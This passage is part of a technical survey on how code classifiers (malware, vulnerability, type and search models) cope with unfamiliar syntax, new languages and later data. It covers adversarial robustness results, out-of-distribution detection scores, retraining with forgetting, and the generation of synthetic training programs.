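The researchers defended this detector against two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and makes small numerical changes to its input. In the second, the attacker can learn about the detector only from its scores, and changes the program file without changing what the program does. The table gives averages over the five months.

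| Training | Success of input changes | Success of file changes | Unmodified malware detected | Training time per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Against input changes | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Against file changes, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Against file changes, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

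Neither defence helped against the other attack. The 3.2% attack success rate in the second row holds only for input changes of the size used in training. When the researchers allowed changes four times as large, the same attack succeeded 75.9% of the time.

The fourth column also shows results on later, unmodified malware. None of the three defences raised the detection rate there, and the last cut it by more than half. The researchers attribute this to training on altered versions of the old malware, which resembled neither the ordinary old files nor the new ones.

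To compare the defences fairly, the researchers attacked only samples that every version of the detector had already caught. The attack percentages therefore exclude malware that the detector misses without any attack. Even with no defence, it misses about 30% of malware this way. A new family that every version missed lowers the detection rate but doesn't affect the robustness score.

### Features that change less over time

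Another way to cope with later malware is to give the detector information that changes more slowly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a standard detector on features of Windows files from September 2019 and earlier. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year.

They then had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, study records of what known malware did when it ran and write rules to recognise that behaviour. They discarded every rule that matched a benign program in the first month's data. A system that combined these rules with the standard detector and the language model's judgement still scored 0.975 after a year. Malware authors can compress or rewrite a file without changing its behaviour, so a rule about behaviour may still apply when the file looks unfamiliar.

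However, the test files date from 2019 and 2020, and Gemini 3 Pro is years newer, so its training data may include published analyses of the same malware families. The one-year gap between training and testing therefore applies to the standard detector but may not apply to the language model.

### Withheld attacks on computer networks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tests the same network-traffic detectors on both small edits and whole categories withheld from training, an experiment that no one has yet done for code. Zaro trained four detectors to label network connections as benign or as attacks. Each connection is a list of 82 numbers, such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro then retrained the detectors six times, leaving out a different family of attacks each time, and tested them on the missing family. Every test used a target false-alarm rate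 of 1%.

| Detector | Known attacks | Known attacks, most damaging edits tried | Withheld families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

An exact solver proved that, for nearly 100% of the attacks tested, no permitted edit could hide the attack from a detector built with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The same type of detector found only 10% of port scans and 4% of password-guessing attacks when those families were missing from its training data. It found almost all of them when those families were included, so the low rates can't be due to the attacks being hard to detect.

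All four detectors recognised one withheld family, attacks that flood a target from many machines at once, though similar floods from single machines had stayed in the training data. For other families, detection depended heavily on the random training sample. The random forest found over 80% of withheld port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three.

Zaro repeated the experiment on a second data set, where the random forest detected 83.3% of withheld attacks, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. Robustness was higher than detection of withheld attacks in every run, but the gap varied a lot.

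These detectors had no adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether it would have helped or harmed them. An unfamiliar attack is also described by the same 82 numbers as a familiar one, so it can't contain anything as new to the model as a syntax-tree node that never occurred in training.

### Unfamiliar languages and broad pretraining

A new programming language is the largest change in syntax a classifier can encounter, but many other things change with it. *GenCodeSearchNet* (Diera, Dahou and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can decide if a description matches a piece of code. The models train on Python and are then tested on Go, Java, JavaScript, Ruby, PHP and R. The R code comes from research in psychology and the social sciences. It seldom contains loops or branches and relies heavily on library functions. If a model does badly on it, the cause could be the language,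 the subject or the researchers' coding style.

Diera and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the tokens in the training code and in each test set. It was 0.80 for R, 0.55 for JavaScript, and 0.54 for a Python test set with renamed functions and variables. A token-based measure can therefore fail to distinguish a new language from new names.

Large language models have usually seen all the common programming languages before any specialised training. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) describes a vulnerability detector that reasons in text before it answers. Its specialised training included no Java, yet it scored an F1 of 0.870 on Java, higher than its 0.723 on Python and 0.737 on C. A version trained without the reasoning scored 0.727 on Java.

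This is good evidence that a detector can apply what it has learned to a language for which it had no labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about unseen syntax, because general pretraining data normally contain a lot of Java. The Java test may also have been easier than the others. Training a version of the detector on Java as well would show how much the lack of labelled Java examples reduced its performance.

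Pretraining on several programming languages does not guarantee equal results across them. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), GPT-4o (2024) scored 0.89 on C, 0.82 on C++ and 0.63 on Java. Two other detectors did better on Java than on C and C++, so the Java cases were not harder for every detector.

Pretraining thus solves only part of the problem. A model pretrained on millions of Java files has already seen Java syntax, but it may still lack labelled Java examples, and the experiments by Hajipour and colleagues showed how much such a gap can hurt performance.

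Rare languages and recent syntax remain difficult because models have had little or no training on them. A feature added to a language after a model's pretraining data ends is absent from the model's data for that language, but it may resemble a feature of another language. Ruby, for instance, let programmers insert values into strings long before JavaScript had template literals, so a model pretrained on both languages before that addition might have handled the new JavaScript syntax by analogy. A new construct with no counterpart in another language would be a harder test.

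A detector of machine-written code may encounter a programming language or a generator (the model that wrote the code) that was absent from its training data. A test that changes both at once can't show which one caused an error. Separating the two causes requires one test set with a new language and familiar generators, and another with a new generator and familiar languages. Each release of a coding model adds another unfamiliar generator, even if its code uses no new syntax.

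### Finding out whether a construct caused the error

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists several reasons why malware changes. Malware developers fix errors, add functions and make some edits to avoid detection. Compilers and libraries also change, and entirely new families appear. A single release can combine several of these changes, and even a compiler update that alters a file's structure alters many other features.

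Benign software also changes over time. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, includes shifts in malware behaviour, benign apps, the mix of malware families and the features that detectors use. An increase in errors over that period could come from any of these shifts.

For vulnerability detectors, the labels change too. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) examines functions that developers believed were sound and later found to be vulnerable. If a training set uses today's labels for old code, the detector learns from discoveries that nobody had made at the time. If it uses the labels of that time, some of its examples are wrong. Either choice changes the measured loss, even without new syntax.

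Tests on real software could still provide values for the two unknowns in the earlier bound for mixed data, but no study in this section reports which test programs contain constructs missing from the training data.

A further step would be to rewrite the programs in older syntax. Suppose a type predictor trained on JavaScript from before 2015 mislabels a function with a template literal. The TypeScript compiler can translate the function into older JavaScript without changing its names, author or label. If the predictor labels the older version correctly, the template literal probably caused the error. If it mislabels that version too, the cause lies elsewhere in the program.

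Researchers would need to check the translation, because the compiler may replace a template literal with calls to `concat` where a programmer would have used `+`, and those calls could also be unfamiliar to the classifier. But the method requires no retraining, and researchers could apply it to any later program whose new constructs have older equivalents. Using it to test an ordinary and a robust version of the same classifier would show which depends more on familiar syntax.

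## Detecting unfamiliar code and adapting to it

When a type predictor trained on JavaScript from before 2015 starts to receive programs with template literals, its developers can try to detect those programs and withhold a label, as Bielik and Vechev's predictor does when it abstains. They can also label some of the new programs and train the model further. Before release, they could also have generated training programs with constructs that their data lacked. Testing these remedies also provides evidence about why the predictor fails. If a few labelled examples of a construct stop the errors, its absence from the training data probably caused them.

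### How a detector scores a program

An out-of-distribution detector scores each program by how unlike the training data it is, and flags the program if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from numbers that the classifier produces anyway. A neural classifier first converts the program into a list of numbers, its representation. From this it calculates a raw score, or logit, $f_i$ for each label i, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

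$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The simplest detector flags a program as unfamiliar if the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label is low. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025) explain in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* that this can fail because the probabilities have to sum to 1. If an unfamiliar program gets a very low probability for most labels, the remaining label gets a high one even if it doesn't fit.

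Another score, the energy, depends on how large the logits are and not only on the gaps between them:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

Here are invented logits for two functions:

| Function | `string` | `number` | `void` | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| familiar, returns a string | 10 | 2 | 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
| returns a template literal | −6 | −7 | 2 | 99.95% | −2.0 |

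The classifier is equally confident about both functions but wrong about the second. The second has much higher energy, which suggests an unfamiliar input.

Other detectors measure distances between representations. A Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from a program to the centre of a class, adjusted for how widely the class spreads in each direction. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the closest training programs.

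The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher unfamiliarity score to a randomly chosen unfamiliar program than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar programs score 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar ones score 3, 5 and 6. The unfamiliar program has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

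### Large losses and weak detectors

The 2026 study *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* tested whether such scores can be used to detect the shifts that cause errors. It covers five pre-trained models: RoBERTa, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and PLBART. The seven tasks are program classification, defect detection, clone detection, code search, program repair, translation between languages, and writing code for changed library interfaces. The researchers fine-tuned each model on familiar programs, then tested it under shifts in syntax, tokens, programmers, time or language. None of the models had robustness training.

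For program classification, the researchers used the shifted test sets from *CodeS*, which contain real programs with unusual syntax trees or tokens. For defect detection, clone detection, search and repair, they created the syntax and token shifts by applying semantics-preserving transformations to the test programs. The table shows the range of changes across the models, in percentage points.

| Task and measure | Syntax shift | Token shift |
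|---|---|---|
| Classification, Python75, accuracy | −12.6 to −15.7 | −1.7 to −4.6 |
| Classification, Java250-S, accuracy | −6.4 to −12.3 | −6.3 to −11.0 |
| Classification, Python800-S, accuracy | +1.2 to +2.1 | −8.2 to −9.9 |
| Defect detection, F1 | −0.6 to +3.3 | −0.8 to −8.6 |
| Clone detection, F1 | −0.4 to +0.1 | −1.5 to −4.9 |
| Search in Python code, mean reciprocal rank | −0.6 to −1.2 | −30.4 to −41.4 |
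| Repair of short Java methods, exact matches | −10.6 to −10.9 | −2.8 to −5.8 |

Mean reciprocal rank is 100% if the right answer always comes first in the search results, and 50% if it always comes second. Testing on code from new programmers or later dates changed classification accuracy by less than two points. In translation, the language shift reduced exact matches from 64–68% to zero.

The researchers tried nine detectors on the classification, defect and clone data. Under syntax shift, the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 53.6% to 58.5%, with Mahalanobis distance the best. When they set the thresholds to accept 95% of familiar programs, the best detector rejected only 10.6% of the shifted ones, compared with the 5% that random rejection would have caught.

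The researchers conclude that a severe loss of accuracy doesn't make a shift easy to detect. Their averages don't quite establish this for Python75, where the losses were largest. The detection figures are averaged over five data sets, including Python800-S, where accuracy rose, and the defect and clone data, where it barely changed. A detector with an average AUROC of 58.5% could still have reached 92.5% on Python75 if it performed at chance (50%) on the other four. The averages do show that no detector worked well on all five data sets.

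A classifier can still label an unfamiliar program correctly. CodeBERT labelled 81.5% of the unusual Java programs correctly, compared with 93.6% of the familiar ones. Rejecting every program that a perfect detector of unusual syntax flagged would therefore discard more than four correct labels for every wrong one.

Detection worked better in code search, where a model matches a description to a piece of code. Under token shift, the score of the best match separated familiar from shifted code with an AUROC of 87.3%. The same score ranks the search results, so a change that lowers it makes the results worse but also makes the shift detectable. For models that write code, one signal reached an AUROC of 99.3% under the language shift, but calculating it requires the correct answer, so it is unusable in practice.

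### Why a model can be wrong on code that looks familiar

Training leads a network to keep information that helps separate the labels, but nothing in that process favors preserving information about a construct that never occurs in the training data. If a function that returns a template literal ends up with the same representation as one that ends in a bare `return;`, both get the same confidence, energy and distance scores, and the detector accepts the wrong label. Bielik and Vechev's edge deletions could cause this, but an ordinary network can also lose the difference gradually from layer to layer.

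The measurements in the 2026 study are compatible with this explanation. The researchers compared the representations of shifted and familiar code using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.940 in settings where every performance measure fell and 0.982 in the others. They also estimated that the representations of shifted code spread over about 12 fewer independent directions than those of familiar code in the settings where every measure fell, and about one fewer in the others.

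Most of that difference came from code search, where the number of directions fell by about 39. It fell by only 1.4 in the classification settings where accuracy dropped, so classifiers could lose accuracy while the overall shape of their representations hardly changed. But these measures describe whole sets of programs and could miss a change that affects only a few.

Fine-tuning may contribute to the problem. In one search setting with a large loss, the similarity in CodeBERT's last layer fell from about 0.975 to 0.917 after fine-tuning. In a setting without losses, fine-tuning made little difference. This agrees with Hajipour and colleagues' finding that models kept more of their ability on withheld elements when most of their weights stayed frozen.

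A detector can find a simple unseen construct without using the classifier's representation. It can parse each new program and look for kinds of syntax-tree node that were absent from the training data, as suggested earlier for counting unseen constructs. This check would flag every template literal, even in programs whose representations closely resemble those of the training programs. Bielik and Vechev's predictor could apply the same check to kinds of edge, and abstain whenever an edge near the position it is predicting is of an unknown kind.

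This check becomes less useful for larger combinations. With 100 kinds of node, there are up to 10,000 parent-child pairs and up to a million chains of three. Grammar rules out many of them, but a check on large enough combinations would still flag nearly every program. Parsing also doesn't show whether the new construct matters for the label.

### Detectors trained on examples of unfamiliar code

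Detectors have done much better when researchers gave them examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Bui (2021), in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*, adds unlabelled outside programs to the training set and changes the loss so that their energy rises while that of familiar programs falls. The added term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

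With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, an outside program with an energy of −8 adds 9 to the loss, while a familiar one at −25 adds nothing. (The paper lists its values for the two limits the other way round, but the formula separates the groups only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is the lower one.)

Bui tested this on classifiers that sort C programs into 104 classes by what they do. The outside programs came from Project CodeNet, a large public collection of code. These are the AUROCs:

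| Classifier | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Energy, ordinary training | Energy, training with outside programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBCNN | 14.7% | 43.7% | 74.1% | 99.95% |
| TreeCaps | 25.5% | 49.1% | 84.3% | 99.95% |
| Bi-LSTM | 9.7% | 56.5% | 82.3% | 95.8% |
| Transformer | 20.9% | 45.5% | 74.0% | 99.97% |

Classification accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The confidence figures are oddly low, far below 50%. Either the classifiers were usually more confident about the outside programs, or the scores have the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, confidence would have beaten ordinary energy for three of the four classifiers.

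The outside programs used for testing also came from Project CodeNet, so the nearly perfect scores show only that a network can learn to recognise one particular source of code. The network might not recognise a new source, let alone a single new construct in an otherwise familiar program.

A case study on predicting method names is closer to ordinary use. Bui set an energy threshold and applied it to test methods from projects outside the training data. The detector flagged 64% of them. On the remaining methods, the F1 score was 74.4, compared with 44.3 after removing the same share at random. The detector caught many of the model's errors, but the model then made predictions for only about a third of the methods.

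Training models with outside programs to recognise unfamiliar code also made their predictions more stable under five semantics-preserving transformations, even though the training included none of these transformations. The share of predictions that changed fell for all five networks and all five transformations, by about 6 percentage points on average. For TBCNN, inserting an unused statement changed 14.6% of predictions, down from 24.9%. Bui did not test whether training against edits helps a model recognise unfamiliar code.

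*Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yan, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors trained with and without examples of unfamiliar inputs. Each input is a comment paired with a piece of code. The first detector, COOD, learns only from familiar pairs and flags those whose comment and code don't seem to match. COOD+ adds a small classifier trained to reject unfamiliar pairs, using examples of four kinds that each make up 1% of the training data.

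| Kind of unfamiliar pair | COOD, Python | COOD+, Python | COOD, Java | COOD+, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer from Stack Overflow | 86.6% | 98.8% | 92.3% | 99.3% |
| Comment with the wrong code | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Comment with some words shuffled | 72.8% | 98.0% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| Code that uses the wrong variable | 49.2% | 97.9% | 48.7% | 91.1% |

In the last row, which is the most relevant, the code looks normal except for one wrong variable name, and COOD did no better than guessing. COOD+ detected most of these errors, but only after training on errors generated by the same program. Without the added classifier, COOD+'s AUROC on Python stayed at 52.6% even with this training.

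None of the four kinds is an unseen construct. Yan and colleagues also trained and tested COOD+ on the same four kinds, so the results don't show how it would handle a fifth. A useful test would be to train a detector on programs with several withheld constructs and check whether it flags a construct that wasn't among them. If developers already have examples of the construct they worry about, a parser can find it just as well.

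Yan and colleagues replaced 15% of the pairs in a code-search test with unfamiliar ones. On Python, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank of a GraphCodeBERT search model from 69.2% to 65.9%. COOD+, used as both filter and search model, reached 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for GraphCodeBERT when the researchers removed exactly the unfamiliar pairs. They suggest that COOD+ also discarded some poor-quality familiar pairs, so part of the improvement came from answering fewer difficult queries.

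### Detecting likely errors

Users usually care more about whether a program's label is wrong than whether the program is unusual. Wang and colleagues built Prom, a tool that estimates whether the label is wrong. It holds back up to 1,000 training examples for calibration. For each new program, Prom finds the calibration examples with the most similar representations, gives the closest ones the most weight, and checks how unusual the prediction would be among them. It combines the votes of several statistical tests to decide whether to accept the prediction.

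Their motivating example is a vulnerability detector trained on code from 2012 to 2014, which had an F1 score above 0.8 on code from the same period and below 0.3 on code from later years. They show a 2012 vulnerability that frees the same memory twice within a single function, and a 2023 vulnerability in which several threads can call the same clean-up routine and free the same memory at the same time. The 2023 code uses ordinary function calls and loops, so a check for new kinds of syntax-tree node would probably not flag it.

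Across 13 models and five tasks, Prom flagged an average of 96% of wrong predictions and fewer than 14% of correct ones. Only one task was bug detection, and the others concerned making programs run faster, such as by choosing which processor should run them. After Wang and colleagues relabelled at most 5% of the flagged examples and retrained the models, performance returned to roughly its original level.

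These figures are much better than those in the 2026 study, but the two sets measure different things. Prom's 96% is the share of wrong predictions it detects, while the AUROCs measure how well a detector separates familiar from shifted code, whether or not the classifier labels that code correctly.

A false-alarm rate of 14% is also harder to accept for a very reliable classifier. If a classifier is wrong on 300 of 1,000 programs, Prom would flag about 288 of those errors and up to 98 correct predictions, so at least 74% of its warnings would be justified. If the classifier is wrong on only 10, Prom would flag nearly all of them but also up to 139 correct predictions, so as few as one warning in 15 would be justified. Unseen constructs matter most for very reliable classifiers.

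Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attackers can fool a malware classifier and the drift detector protecting it at the same time, though less predictably than they can fool the classifier alone.

### Retraining on new code

*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* tested adaptation by training models on 80% of the labelled examples of shifted code and testing them on the other 20%. Plain fine-tuning trains only on the new examples, while replay mixes in old ones. A third method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data. Its results were mostly close to those of plain fine-tuning.

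| Task, model and shift | Shifted code: before | Fine-tuning | Replay | Familiar code: before | Fine-tuning | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java classification, CodeBERT, syntax | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Java classification, CodeBERT, tokens | 82.6 | 85.9 | 84.3 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Repair, CodeT5, syntax | 11.0 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 24.8 | 27.5 |
| Python search, CodeBERT, tokens | 26.6 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
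| Java to C# translation, CodeT5, language | 0.0 | 41.0 | 34.5 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 35.2 |

The scores are percentages: accuracy for classification, mean reciprocal rank for search, and exact matches for repair and translation.

Adapting to syntax shift helped repair (third row) much more than classification (first row). In classification, training on about 12,000 labelled programs with unusual syntax trees raised accuracy by less than one point. That gain could be chance, since an accuracy of 82% measured on 3,000 programs has a standard error of 0.7 points. In repair, exact matches on shifted code more than doubled and exceeded the model's original score on familiar code.

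The way the researchers made the two shifts may explain the difference. In the repair test, fixed rules rewrote the programs, so the training examples contained the same kinds of rewrites as the test. The classification programs were unusual in ways that no single rule produced, so training on one may not help with another. They may also be harder to classify. In either case, a shortage of examples with unusual syntax can't fully explain the loss of accuracy on these programs. In Hajipour and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, restoring half the examples of one missing element recovered most of the loss.

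The last row of the table shows that adapting a model to a new task can make it worse at an old one. After plain fine-tuning, CodeT5 learned the new translation task but no longer produced any exact matches on the old one. Replay preserved about half of the old performance, but CodeT5 improved less on the new task.

The study also tested a search procedure for choosing the adaptation data. The procedure used four measurements of the representations to rank the classes of shifted examples by difficulty. It put more examples from the hard classes into training and more from the easy ones into validation, then tried different weightings and kept the best configurations. For RoBERTa in code search, the reported mean reciprocal rank rose from 57.4% with ordinary replay to 66.2% with the search. In program repair, CodeT5 gained 0.8 points and PLBART lost 1.2.

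These comparisons are biased in favour of the new method. Moving easy examples into the validation set can raise a score even if the model doesn't improve. The search also reused the validation data to choose its configurations. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say that their gains may be optimistic. A fair test would compare all the methods on one fixed set of programs that the search never used.

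New constructs tend to appear a few at a time, so a model may need several rounds of adaptation. Weyssow and colleagues fine-tuned models on their five groups of withheld library interfaces, one group at a time. Their GPT-2-style model gained about 7.5 points on the first group, but lost three quarters of that gain over the next four rounds.

Their second model, in the style of RoBERTa, forgot more. The table shows how many percentage points it had lost on each earlier group by the end, and its accuracy on the last group, from the Java library Guava.

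| Method | General | Security | Android | Web | Accuracy on Guava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.0 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 38.9% |
| Replay of 200 old examples | 5.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 | 3.9 | 40.2% |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 5.9 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 35.7% |

Storing 200 old examples roughly halved the forgetting on two of the groups and did not reduce the model's performance on the newest one. The version of the penalty called synaptic intelligence protected most of the old knowledge better, but the model learned the last group less well. Weyssow and colleagues also retrained the model on all the earlier examples in every round. Its accuracy on the old interfaces improved over time, but it scored only 33.1% on Guava.

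The models predicted library calls rather than classifying programs, and the interfaces introduced new names more than new syntax. But the same process could harm a robust classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning on programs with a new construct might teach it the construct but erase some of its resistance to edits. Repeating the adversarial training in each round might prevent this, but it would slow the updates. In the monthly malware experiments described earlier, the defences that used only recent malware made each update take three to four times as long.

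### Generating programs with missing constructs

A third option is to create the missing examples in advance. A generator can build programs from the language's grammar, without starting from existing programs as the edits in a perturbation model do. To build an expression, it picks a grammar rule at random, then picks rules for the expression's parts until nothing is left to fill in. If the rules include template literals, some of the generated programs will contain them, even if no real training program did.

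Researchers have long trained models on generated programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016) samples programs from a small language and generates suitable inputs for them. The model has to work out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, so running each sampled program on its inputs completes a training example. Voigt and colleagues also used a grammar to generate the formulas in their experiments.

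*Automatic Tuning of Local Memory Use on GPGPUs* (Han and Abdelrahman, 2014) describes a model that predicts whether a particular optimisation would speed up a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. To train it, the researchers generated many artificial kernels and measured how each performed with and without the optimisation. The model was right nearly 95% of the time, on average, on eight real kernels. This suggests that training on generated programs can carry over to real ones, though eight kernels is a small sample. The generated kernels also imitated common data-access patterns, which the researchers had to know beforehand.

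Generated programs may not resemble the ones people write. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (2019) warns that researchers often use randomly generated programs for both training and testing, which hides any mismatch with real use. A random JavaScript function might return a template literal full of meaningless names, while programmers mostly use template literals for messages, web addresses and identifiers. A type predictor trained on such functions could learn the syntax of template literals but not what programmers usually use them for.

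Random sampling also tends to repeat common structures. *Finding needles in a haystack* (2021) addresses this by choosing a structurally diverse subset of artificial examples for models that must handle new combinations of familiar parts. It measures diversity by the number of abstract templates in the sample and by how evenly the sample covers individual elements and their combinations. For samples of fewer than 10,000 examples, results on artificial test data correlated with results on human-annotated data.

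One could test whether generated programs help with an unseen construct by removing the construct from the real training data, adding generated examples of it, and evaluating the classifier on real programs. Experiments by Hajipour and colleagues suggest that the gain could be large if the generated examples were as useful as real ones.

The correct label is often the hardest part to generate. A compiler can supply it for type prediction, as it did for Bielik and Vechev, and any expression that is just a template literal is a string. One can label programs for optimisation by running and timing them. No comparable procedure exists for vulnerabilities. A crash during testing can prove that a function is faulty, but a function that doesn't crash may still be faulty. An analysis tool can label the programs automatically, but the classifier then also learns the tool's mistakes. Asking a language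 model to write a vulnerable function may produce more natural code, but someone still has to check that the vulnerability is there.

Starting with a program known to be sound and inserting a flaw can avoid some of this, and it gives one example of each label. Both versions should contain the new construct, because if the generator used `yield` only in vulnerable functions, a classifier could learn to treat `yield` itself as a sign of a vulnerability. The construct should also determine the label in some of the generated programs, as with template literals added by an edit.
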